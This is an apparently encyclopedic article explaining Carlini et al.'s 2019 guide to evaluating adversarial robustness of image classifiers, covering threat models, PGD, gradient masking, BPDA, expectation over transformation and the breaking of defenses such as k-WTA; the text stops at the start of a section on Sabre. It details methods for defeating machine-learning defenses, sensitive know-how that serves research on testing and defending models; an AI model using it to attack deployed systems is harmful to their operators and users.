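# Carlini et al.'s 2019 guide "On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness"

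## Why the guide was written

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually only slightly, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the most familiar cases, an attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a classifier that had labeled the photograph correctly then gives it a different label. Spam filters, malware detectors and voice assistants are open to the same kind of attack. Researchers have proposed many defenses, which are models or added components meant to stay correct on adversarial examples, but most have turned out not to work.

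In February 2019, nine researchers from Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen posted *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses (Carlini et al., 2019). They cited seventeen papers that had exposed wrong or incomplete evaluations, and complained that real progress had become hard to identify. They blamed much of this on how difficult defenses are to test.

### What a robustness test tries to measure

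Defining a "small" change requires a measure of distance and a limit. For images, researchers commonly use the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any pixel value. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. Given an original image $x$, the attacker may choose any image $x'$ with $\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, and wins if the model misclassifies it. A common choice is ε = 8/255. Image files store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker raise or lower every value at once by up to 8 levels.

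Clean accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly when nobody attacks it. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack within the budget. Behind robust accuracy stands an ideal quantity, which Carlini and colleagues write as the expected worst-case loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } x} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

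Here $f$ is the model, $y$ is the correct label, and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. If $L$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, one minus this quantity is the true robust accuracy.

The outer average is easy to estimate from a few hundred or a thousand test images. The maximum inside it is hard to estimate because a tester learns very little about a maximum from random sampling. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would all pass with probability $(1-10^{-9})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 0.9990005, so the chance of seeing a failure is just under 0.1%. To have a 50% chance of seeing one, the tester would need roughly 693 million trials.

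That failure rate might be tolerable if inputs were random, but an attacker needs only one bad input and will search for it. A tester can't try every possible input. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small color photographs, consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and at ε = 8/255 each can take up to 17 values. A single photograph therefore has up to $17^{3072}$ possible versions, a number with nearly 3,800 digits.

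So testers search, and the standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It relies on the gradient of the loss, which shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would make the model's answer worse. From a random starting point within the budget, PGD repeats one update:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)\big)\Big)$$

The term in the large brackets moves every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then moves any value outside the budget or the valid color range to the nearest allowed value. Although the attack's name includes "descent", this form performs gradient ascent. For example, suppose a pixel value starts at 100, with a step of 2 levels, a budget of 8 and no random start. If the gradient keeps pointing upward, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and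 108, and stays at 108. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes only one such step.

### Attacks give upper bounds and proofs give lower bounds

Each adversarial example an attack finds is a real failure of the model, but the attack may miss others, so it can only give an upper bound on robustness. Suppose a model classifies 95 of 100 clean images correctly, and projected gradient descent (PGD) finds adversarial examples for 35 of those 95. The model's robust accuracy on the 100 images is then at most 60%, and it could be much lower, since a better attack might succeed on some of the remaining 60.

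A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no allowed change to a given image will alter the model's answer. If someone proves this for 30 of the correctly classified images, robust accuracy on the hundred is at least 30%, so it lies between 30% and 60%. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but a proof gives no guarantee for images it doesn't cover. In 2019 the methods also mostly required networks designed for such proofs, and checking even a modestly sized ordinary network often took more computing power than was available. The best defenses without proofs appeared to be orders of magnitude more robust than any defense with one.

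Those estimates came from attacks, so they were only upper bounds on robustness. A weak attack gives a high upper bound even when the model is not robust, and the reported result then looks the same as a robust model's.

### Gradient masking

PGD relies on gradients to find adversarial examples, so it can fail against a defense that lacks useful ones. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls this gradient masking. For example, a defense might round every pixel value to one of a few levels before passing the image to an ordinary classifier. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere. PGD then takes a step of size zero and returns more or less the original image. The attack fails on image after image, and the tester reports a robust accuracy close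 to the clean accuracy.

The adversarial examples still exist. An attacker can often find them by attacking a similar model that lacks the rounding step, since adversarial examples made for one model frequently fool another. The attacker can also replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, a technique Athalye and colleagues call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

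Rounding belongs to a type they call shattered gradients, where the gradient is missing or wrong. Defenses that randomize the model or its input cause stochastic gradients, so a gradient from one random draw is a poor guide to the next. When a defense runs a network many times, feeding each output back in, the long computation can make the gradient shrink toward zero or grow very large. Designers can cause these problems unintentionally. For example, training a network against single-step attacks can make its gradients point the wrong way close to each image, with little change further out.

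### The broken defenses

By 2017, attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had mostly failed, and several groups were trying to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. They began with an attacker who did not know a detector was present and made images that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence. Against this attacker, six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than people had believed. Carlini and Wagner then built an attack for each detector that aimed to fool the classifier and the detector together, and these attacks defeated all ten.

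An attack counted as breaking a detector only if even a defender willing to reject half of all legitimate images would catch just half of the adversarial ones, which is no better than tossing a coin. On both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the attack could break five of the ten detectors without changing the image any more than it would have with no detector.

The 2018 study concerned the research community more directly, because the defenses it attacked had just passed peer review at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Testing against iterative attacks had become standard practice by then. Athalye and colleagues attacked each defense within the budget its designers had chosen, so nobody could object that they had changed the terms of the test. The accuracies below are those the defenses retained under these attacks.

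| Defense | How it works | Dataset and budget | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10, 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs by their distances to neighbors | CIFAR-10, 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 5% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image first | ImageNet, 0.005 ($\ell_2$) | 0% |
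| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomly switches off neurons | CIFAR-10, 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0% |
| Input randomization | Randomly resizes and pads the image | ImageNet, 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image toward a more probable one | CIFAR-10, 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a close match from an image generator | MNIST, 0.005 ($\ell_2$) | 55% |
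| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | CIFAR-10, 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds examples made against an earlier model | CIFAR-10, 0.015 ($\ell_\infty$) | 15% |

The budget of 0.031 is 8/255 as a decimal. The $\ell_2$ figures measure the root-mean-square change across the image. ImageNet is a much larger and harder collection of photographs. The table gives results for thermometer encoding, input transformations and PixelDefend each used alone, though their designers also proposed combining each with adversarial training.

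Later writers count these results in different ways. Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers with unproven claims of robustness to white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model. They excluded two papers with provable claims and one that claimed security only against attackers without that knowledge. Seven of the nine defenses relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those seven completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partially, though their conclusion counts all seven as circumvented. The six include a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, which its designers had not proposed as a defense.

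The two remaining defenses were forms of adversarial training. The plain version trains the network to minimize the worst-case loss given earlier, using PGD to approximate the maximum at each step. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either defense's accuracy under attack below what its designers had reported. This is only modest support for cascade adversarial training, because its designers had claimed much less.

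The later sections of *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describe how seven teams went wrong in testing their defenses. The team behind stochastic activation pruning had tried only a single gradient step, computed from one random draw. The designers of input randomization considered a stronger attack over many random choices but dismissed it as "computationally impossible"; Athalye and colleagues ran one by averaging gradients over random draws. PixelDefend's designers likewise ruled out an attack on the complete system, citing vanishing gradients and the computation required. The last two teams took the difficulty of running an attack as evidence that no attack would work.

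Thermometer encoding is perhaps the most embarrassing result. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, using their own attack, which turned out to be comparatively weak. Under a stronger attack, the combined model was significantly less robust than one trained adversarially without the encoding, although the original tests had shown an improvement.

### From a conference talk to a nine-author paper

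The 2018 study won a best paper award at ICML, another major machine-learning conference, and the award gave its authors a second talk. Nicholas Carlini devoted the talk entirely to advice on evaluating defenses, then published the advice on a web page titled *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*. There, Carlini (2018) argued that weak evaluation was a problem across the whole field, not just in the ICLR papers.

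The page opens with an analogy to rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Anyone can read the message by moving the letters back 13 places. If the designer switches to 14 places, the old attack fails, but the new cipher is just as worthless because an attacker can move the letters back 14. A defense that stops only existing attacks may be no better, so it has to be tested against an adaptive attack, which is designed to break that particular defense.

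Carlini's second argument, for readers unconvinced by the analogy, was that another defense that worked against an attacker limited to existing methods would add nothing, because that problem had "already been solved a hundred times over." Over 200 defense papers were already on the preprint site arXiv, and well over half of them described such defenses.

Much of the page went into the guide, some of it nearly word for word, and Carlini later put a notice at the top of the page sending readers to the guide. The guide is longer and adds a discussion of threat models (the stated goals, knowledge and capabilities of the attacker) and advice on releasing code and handling randomized defenses. It also softens some claims. For example, Carlini had written that no reasonable threat model allows an attacker 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000, which the nine authors changed to say that few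 do.

Carlini's co-authors were Anish Athalye, Nicolas Papernot, Wieland Brendel, Jonas Rauber, Dimitris Tsipras, Ian Goodfellow, Aleksander Mądry and Alexey Kurakin, in order of their contribution to the text. Some of them had developed defenses, which makes it harder to read the guide as a complaint by attackers about defenders. Mądry and Tsipras had helped develop the adversarial training that survived the attacks of 2018, and Goodfellow had co-authored thermometer encoding, a defense that those attacks broke.

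Carlini and colleagues wrote the guide for people who build defenses and for the readers and reviewers who judge the resulting papers. The first part sets out principles they expected to last. The second is a checklist of common errors, with the reasoning behind each item. They dated the checklist 18 February 2019, predicted that the most common flaws would change, and promised a "living document" that they would update in a public repository.

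The need for such advice has continued. In August 2019, Carlini wrote in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* that there were several hundred defense papers and that most of the defenses had been quickly broken. In 2025, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that many robustness assessments still relied on mismatched models, unverified implementations and uneven computing budgets.

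The guide received few updates after its release. In a copy of the repository from June 2025, the changelog has just two entries, one for the initial release on 18 February and one for a note on author order two days later, both misdated 2018. The changelog is incomplete, since the source text in that copy contains material absent from the version posted in February 2019, including a test that doubles the number of random starting points and a paragraph on why limits to an attacker's computing power are rarely worth assuming. These additions refine the 2019 advice and leave its list of flaws largely unchanged.

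## Stating the threat model and attacking your own defense

Before running any attack, the designers of a defense have to write down what they claim for it. Athalye and colleagues give a model claim of 90% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ changes of at most 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access. A single attack that stays within that limit and lowers accuracy to 80% would refute the claim. A vaguer claim, such as "this layer makes the network more robust", can't be refuted because its designers can always reply that they never meant to stop the attack in question. A claim to stop every attack is false from the start, since an attacker without limits can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for a threat model even from designers who have no particular attacker in mind and only want to measure worst-case reliability.

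The attacker's goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one chosen wrong label (a targeted attack). Resisting untargeted attacks is the stronger claim, because every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one. The guide still recommends trying both, because aiming at each wrong label in turn sometimes works when just pushing the input away from the right label doesn't. Some errors may not matter. For example, the maker of a malware filter may worry only about malicious programs that pass as harmless.

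Designers usually define the attacker's capabilities with a distance measure and a budget, both of which depend on the task. If an input is a list of yes-or-no features, counting the flipped features makes more sense than measuring the largest change. A malware author doesn't need to keep changes small as long as the program still does its damage. Designers should also say whether the attacker can set the model's inputs directly. Image researchers usually assume the attacker can, but the features a malware detector computes from a file can be hard to reverse-engineer.

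The guide gives two ways to turn robustness into a number. One is the worst-case loss within a budget, averaged over images, as given earlier. The other needs no budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x' \in A_{x,y}} \mathcal{D}(x,x')\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distance measure, and $A_{x,y}$ is the set of inputs that count as adversarial examples for image $x$ with label $y$. In an untargeted attack, this set contains every input that the model labels as something other than $y$. The formula averages the distance from each image to its nearest adversarial example. If the nearest adversarial examples for three images lie 2, 5 and 11 levels away, the average minimum distance is 6. At a budget of 8 levels, the attacker can defeat two of the three, so robust accuracy is one third. An attack may miss the nearest adversarial example and find a more distant one, so the measured distance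 is again only an upper bound.

### What a defender may keep secret

The guide adopts a rule that Kerckhoffs stated for ciphers in 1883, that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the system works. A white-box evaluation also gives the attacker the model's weights. A defense that survives it will also survive black-box attackers, who can only query the model or know even less, but the reverse isn't always true. Athalye and colleagues think that even if the defender keeps the weights secret, a credible threat model should reveal the architecture and training algorithm and allow queries. They also object to limiting the attacker's computing power. A model is no more robust than another just because finding an adversarial example for it takes ten seconds instead of one.

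Carlini and colleagues allow defenders to keep a secret, as cryptographers do with their keys, on two conditions. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker must be unable to learn anything about it by querying the system. A defense that draws new random numbers for every input qualifies, because an attacker who knows the distribution still can't use earlier draws to predict the next one.

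Suppose the defender draws a single secret random vector and adds it to the network's output for every input. An attacker with a copy of the network runs an image through it, submits the same image to the defended system, and subtracts the first output from the second. The difference is the secret vector, so the attacker has extracted it with one query.

### Attacks outside the threat model, and the dispute over ℓp budgets

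Attackers have to respect the stated threat model too. Suppose a defense claims robustness to changes with an $\ell_2$ norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) of at most 1.5, and someone fools the defended model by changing each pixel value by up to 0.1. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the $\ell_2$ norm of such a change can reach $0.1\sqrt{3072}$, or about 5.5. Carlini and colleagues would call this useful research, since it suggests that the defense has limited practical value. But it doesn't break the defense, because the designers never claimed to stop changes that large.

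That is fair to defenders, but it also lets them choose a convenient threat model. Critics have made this complaint about $\ell_p$ budgets, such as $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) proposes, as a minimum standard, that anyone who studies a set of rules in a security context should give at least one convincing example of a situation where those rules apply. That is difficult for many $\ell_p$ budgets. Someone trying to get a banned photograph past a filter can crop it, rotate it or draw on it, and has little reason to keep every pixel value within 8 levels of the original.

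Carlini and colleagues concede that the $\ell_p$ threat model is "highly limited" and doesn't match real threats well. They defend it because it is precise enough for principled work and lets researchers, in theory, compute measures of robustness. They add that a model that fails against $\ell_p$ changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers.

*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) concludes that these budgets are worth studying, but its version of the objection challenges this last argument. In this version, the threat model is too weak, because real attackers face no such limit, and also too strong, because it gives the attacker complete control over the model's input. Only the second problem weakens the guide's argument. A person who puts a sticker on a road sign can't set the individual pixels that a car's camera records, so a network might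 fail against $\ell_\infty$ changes and still withstand the sticker. The guide's inference is most reliable when attackers submit digital files directly.

The case for $\ell_p$ budgets as a well-defined exercise is stronger, and researchers have not finished it. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) calls robustness to small perturbations a "toy" problem and says progress has been slow even on that.

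### Designing the adaptive attack

Once the designers have fixed their claim, they have to try to refute it. Running standard attacks from a software package at their default settings is easy but proves little, because researchers developed those attacks, and chose those settings, on earlier models. For example, a step size that suits an ordinary network may be useless on one with a new kind of layer. Carlini and colleagues recommend starting with PGD for $\ell_\infty$ budgets and an attack by Carlini and Wagner for $\ell_2$, but they expect designers to work out why their defense might stop these attacks and modify the attacks accordingly.

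Testing against an attacker who doesn't know that the defense exists proves even less. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in their 2017 study of detectors only because they wanted to show that some detectors failed even then. In the guide, Carlini et al. regret that the study didn't make this purpose explicit and ask others to stop citing it to support that threat model.

An evaluation must not rely on the fast gradient sign method alone either. Its inventors proposed this one-step attack to show that neural networks behave almost linearly, not as a strong test. Many defenses achieve near-perfect results against it, sometimes only because training on one-step attacks has masked the gradient.

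Running more attacks helps only if they differ. The Basic Iterative Method, for example, is PGD without the random starting point. A defense that masks gradients will usually stop both, so reporting both adds little evidence. The guide also warns against testing an adversarially trained model only with the attack used to train it. That attack may have been the strongest available before training, but the model has since adapted to it.

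The loss function often needs the most thought. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that adds random noise to an image and measures how far the model's class scores move. Its designers claimed it caught 71.4% of attacks. Ordinary PGD does badly against it because PGD drives the score of the wrong class abnormally high, which the detector detects. Tramèr and colleagues instead used PGD to match the attacked image's scores to those of a normal image from another class. The detector then caught only 17% of adversarial examples with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When they also averaged over the noise, it caught none.

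### Non-differentiable parts and randomness

For a component without a useful gradient, BPDA uses a smooth substitute, but only in the backward pass, which computes the gradient. The forward pass, which computes the model's answer, still runs the real component. If a preprocessing step $g$ returns nearly the same image that it received, as rounding and denoising do, the substitute can be a function that changes nothing:

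$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

With rounding, the attacker rounds the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the rounded image, and uses that gradient to change the unrounded one. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. The real component has to stay in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both passes, they found the attack completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times weaker against thermometer encoding.

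Thermometer encoding needs a different substitute because its output doesn't resemble its input. With ten levels, it compares a pixel value with ten thresholds and turns 0.66 into 1111110000. For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced the jump at each threshold with a gradual ramp. Under the designers' own attack, a network with this encoding and no adversarial training kept 50% accuracy at ε = 0.031. The BPDA attack cut its accuracy to 1% with an ε about half as large.

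Against a randomized defense, the attacker averages gradients over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x),y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x),y)$$

Here $r$ stands for the defense's random choices, and $f_r$ is the model under those choices. The number of draws $n$ can be small. Athalye and colleagues got useful gradients against stochastic activation pruning with ten draws per step.

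An attacker should redraw the defense's random choices at every step. The designers of input randomization had attacked their defense using a small fixed set of resizing and padding patterns. Their attack left the model with 32.8% accuracy because it fitted those patterns and worked less well on others. When Athalye and colleagues averaged over new draws, accuracy fell to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model got the image wrong ten times out of ten. The enormous number of random choices a defense could make, which designers sometimes cite in its favor, often gives little protection, since an image that fools the model under a moderate number of choices tends to fool it under the rest.

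### When to add gradient-free and transfer attacks

BPDA and averaging address problems the designer already knows about. Gradient-free attacks can reveal gradient masking that nobody has noticed, and the guide recommends trying at least one. Some, including ZOO, SPSA and NES, estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and recording how the model's confidence changes. These can fail if the defense hides or rounds its confidence values.

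Hard-label attacks use only the model's final label, so a defense is less likely to stop them by accident. The best-known example in 2019 was the Boundary Attack, which searches along the border between the right label and a wrong one for a point closer to the original image. It often finds adversarial examples about as close to the original as those from the best white-box attacks, but it needs many more queries. Randomized models defeated most gradient-free attacks of the time, so an attack's failure against such a model is weak evidence that the model is robust.

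A transfer attack uses adversarial examples made on a substitute model, so it does not need the defended model's gradients. Carlini and colleagues suggest using a substitute as similar to the defended model as possible, trained on the same data. The undefended version of the same network is a good first choice. Examples that fool several substitutes at once transfer better. Tramèr and colleagues are less hopeful about transfer attacks because even the best typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%.

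### A worked case: k-Winners-Take-All

Three months after the guide appeared, *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) proposed a defense that deliberately destroys the gradient. Most image networks pass each layer's outputs through the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero. The k-Winners-Take-All function (k-WTA) instead keeps only the layer's $k$ largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. The version with the strongest reported results keeps a tenth of the outputs, or 100 out of 1,000.

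If a tiny change to the image lifts the 101st largest output just above the 100th, one value drops to zero, another jumps from zero to full size, and the next layer receives a noticeably different input, which can cause more swaps further on. Xiao and colleagues proved that, for a layer with random weights, the change needed to set off such a swap shrinks as the layer gets wider. They also considered BPDA, but knew of no smooth approximation to a k-WTA network and expected any approximation's errors to build up rapidly from layer to layer.

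They claimed white-box robustness on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues quote the claimed figure for the adversarially trained network as 50.0%, but the original table has 50.7%.

| Test | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Transfer from a different network | 62.6% | 73.4% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 13.3% | 51.4% |
| PGD variant with momentum, 20 steps | 13.1% | 50.7% |
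| Attack by Tramèr and colleagues, 100 steps | 0% | 0.16% |

The first four rows come from Xiao and colleagues. Their evaluation includes four white-box attacks and a black-box test, but much of it adds little. The momentum attack is closely related to PGD and gave almost the same figures. The two remaining white-box attacks look for small $\ell_2$ changes, while the claim concerned $\ell_\infty$. None of the four white-box attacks ran for more than 40 steps.

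Xiao and colleagues knew that black-box attacks outperforming white-box ones are a sign of masked gradients. To check for this, they made adversarial examples on an independently trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. The defended network kept 67.2% accuracy, compared with 50.7% under white-box attack, so they saw no sign of masking. But two networks with the same design can differ greatly inside if their training starts from different random weights, and adversarial examples may then transfer poorly between them. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also describes the paper's transfer test as weak and non-adaptive, and notes that the paper did not test an attacker who could query the network and had all its training data. Because the check compared the white-box attacks with a weak black-box attack, it could not rule out gradient masking.

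Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then moved away from a clean image in a random direction, changing it by at most 0.1%, and plotted the gap between the score of the correct class and the next highest score. The gap stayed roughly constant between jumps to new levels. On such a surface, the gradient describes the slope of one small plateau and gives no information about the jumps at its edge, so PGD was following slopes that ended almost immediately.

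Their solution was to estimate the average gradient over a whole neighborhood of the image:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(f(x+\delta),y)\big], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \quad \sigma = 8/255$$

At each step, the attack averaged over 20,000 random perturbations δ, which smoothed out the individual jumps and left the broader trend. Over 100 steps, that is two million evaluations per image. The k-WTA network contains no randomness, but its jumps affect an attacker much as noise would, and averaging works against both.

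The paper is ambiguous about how the estimate was made. Its formula averages the gradients at the perturbed images, but its text describes a black-box attack that compares the model's loss at different points. The two methods would give the same answer for a smooth network. For k-WTA, only differences in loss reflect the jumps between plateaus, so the description in the text is more plausible.

The attack reduced the adversarially trained k-WTA network to 0.16% accuracy. An ordinary ReLU network with the same training had kept 43.6% in Xiao and colleagues' tests, so k-WTA appears to have ruined the adversarial training it was meant to improve. This probably happened because the attack used during training was too weak. Xiao and colleagues trained the network on adversarial examples from eight-step PGD, and a network doesn't learn to resist adversarial examples that PGD can't reliably find.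 Thermometer encoding had weakened adversarial training in the same way.

Tramèr and colleagues did not need a smooth approximation to k-WTA. They leave it to the reader to find one that would let an attacker use gradient descent directly.

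## Checking that a failed attack means a robust model

A weak attack can make a fragile model look robust, so Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the results of several attacks. Some combinations of results are impossible if every attack works properly. A tester who finds one knows that an attack has gone wrong, though not necessarily why.

An attacker with a larger budget or more knowledge can still do everything a weaker attacker can, so their best attack can't be worse. Most of the checks follow from this.

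### Comparing attacks

An iterative attack such as PGD should fool the model on at least as many images as a single-step attack. It can reach any image within the budget that the single step can reach, and it can correct its direction after each step. If it does worse, Athalye and colleagues think it is probably stuck at a point where no small move helps, even though better adversarial examples exist farther away. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss on a single image after each step. The loss should move mostly in the attacker's favor. If it doesn't, a smaller step size may help.

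Sometimes an attack fails because of a flaw in the attack software. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues found in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) that the PGD code in the four most-used Python attack libraries returned the last image the attack reached, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. An attack that fools the model at step 12 but no longer does when it ends at step 20 then counts as a failure.

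A larger budget should never lower the attack's success rate, since every change of at most 8 levels is also a change of at most 16. Clean accuracy is robust accuracy at a budget of zero, so no model can be more accurate under a competent attack than without one. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the budget, which makes any rise in accuracy easy to see.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes such a violation in networks not designed as defenses. The networks decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. An automated version of PGD did not become steadily more successful against one of them as ε grew, and two others gave gradients of exactly zero. The networks' predicted probabilities were often so close to 0 or 1 that the computer rounded them to those values, which left the attack with no gradient to follow. A modified loss function solved the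 problem.

An attack that can change an image without limit should always succeed, because it can replace the image with a different one. If it fails, the tester is applying it incorrectly. The curve of accuracy against perturbation size should therefore extend far enough to reach 0%. The success rate of an unbounded attack is uninformative, so testers should instead report the mean or median distance between the original images and their adversarial examples.

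Doubling the number of attack steps should leave the result almost unchanged. If accuracy still falls, the reported figure depends on when the tester stopped. The number of steps needed grows with the budget and shrinks with the step size. For example, an attack that moves a pixel value by 0.1 levels at a time needs 80 steps just to reach the edge of an 8-level budget. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at ε = 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of one level each, though one defense required a million. Black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. This check is weak by itself, because PGD that is stuck on a zero gradient gives the same result after 100 steps as after 200.

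White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks, because an attacker who knows the whole model can also run the black-box attack. When a black-box attack does better, the defense is probably masking its gradients. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to look at the images on which only the black-box attack succeeded and work out what they have in common. As a cruder check, they suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images. If any change succeeds where the main attack failed, the main attack needs improvement.

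A defense can withstand attacks at one perturbation budget and fail at another. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defenses that compress and rebuild an image before classifying it. Against one of them, PGD with true gradients was generally the best or nearly the best attack, but at ε = 16/255 an attack using approximate gradients sometimes did better.

A defense that passes looks like the one in *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024), which reports these accuracies:

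| Attack | Budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 step | 8/255 | 76.31% |
| PGD, 20 steps, transferred from another network | 8/255 | 59.17% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 8/255 | 43.65% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 16/255 | 10.70% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 32/255 | 0.49% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 64/255 | 0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 255/255 | 0% |

Random sampling also found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed, though with only 100 samples per image. The paper concludes that the method does not cause obfuscated gradients, but these results can't establish that. The tests come from a list of warning signs by Athalye and colleagues, which doesn't include doubling the number of steps.

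### Why no classifier beats guessing at ε = 0.5

Some reported accuracies are impossible whatever the defense. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and let $g$ be the solid gray image in which every value is 0.5. For any image $x$ and any pixel $i$,

$$0 \le x_i \le 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad |x_i - 0.5| \le 0.5$$

With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, the attacker can therefore turn every image in the test set into $g$. The classifier has to give $g$ some label $c$, and it will be right only about the images whose true label is $c$. Its robust accuracy can't exceed the share of the most common class, which is 10% if there are ten equally common classes. Choosing the label at random doesn't help, since the expected accuracy is then a weighted average of the class shares. (An attacker limited to whole color levels needs a slightly larger budget, 128/255, because 127.5 is not a whole number.)

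At ε = 1, the attacker can submit any image, so accuracy should fall to 0% for any classifier that uses more than one label.

Images usually become unrecognizable well before ε = 0.5. Carlini and colleagues say this happens at about 0.2 for most CIFAR-10 images, while people can often still read MNIST digits at 0.3. They also note that the median $\ell_2$ distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so a larger median distance to adversarial examples isn't plausible for any defense.

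### Counting image by image

Testers who run several attacks often report the accuracy under each and treat the lowest figure as the robust accuracy, which can greatly overstate robustness. Suppose a model classifies ten clean images correctly. Attack A fools it on images 7 to 10, and attack B fools it on images 1 to 4. Accuracy is 60% under either attack, but the model classifies only images 5 and 6 correctly under both, so its robust accuracy is at most 20%.

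Let $f(a(x))$ be 1 if the model is right about image $x$ after attack $a$, and 0 if it is wrong. Carlini and colleagues want testers to report the left side of this inequality and not the right:

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\,\min_{a} f(a(x)) \;\le\; \min_{a}\,\operatorname*{mean}_{x} f(a(x))$$

The left side takes the worst result for each image and then averages, which represents an attacker who tries every attack and keeps whatever works. The right side represents an attacker who must choose one attack for the entire test set. Carlini and colleagues say that the two figures are often close in practice, because one attack usually dominates. Reporting the worst result for each image also avoids verdicts such as "defense A is better against attack X, and defense B against attack Y", which are not very informative if one attack is much weaker than the other.

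### What to publish

Even a careful evaluation can contain mistakes its authors miss, so Carlini and colleagues recommend that they publish their full source code and the exact trained model they tested. The code should include a one-line command that runs the complete defense on an input. Defense designers tend to write code that runs large evaluations quickly, and this code can be hard for outsiders to follow. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long reimplementing the ICLR defenses as attacking them.

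A paper proposing a defense should give every attack's settings, especially the number of steps, and explain how its authors chose them. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks to a huge table of similar ones. They also ask for accuracy on clean inputs, since a defense that ruins it may be useless where attacks are rare. If the defense is a detector, the paper should plot how many legitimate inputs the detector rejects at each threshold.

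Comparisons with earlier defenses should use their corrected scores. If a defense was reported at 99% accuracy and a later attack reduced it to 80%, a new defense should be compared against the 80%. The comparison is fair only if the new defense is tested with equally strong attacks. In 2018, Carlini complained that papers most often compared a new defense's accuracy under old, fixed attacks with an older defense's accuracy under adaptive attacks.

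### The Sabre case

*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposed a defense that filters noise out of an input and reconstructs the input before classification. IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, accepted the paper for 2024.

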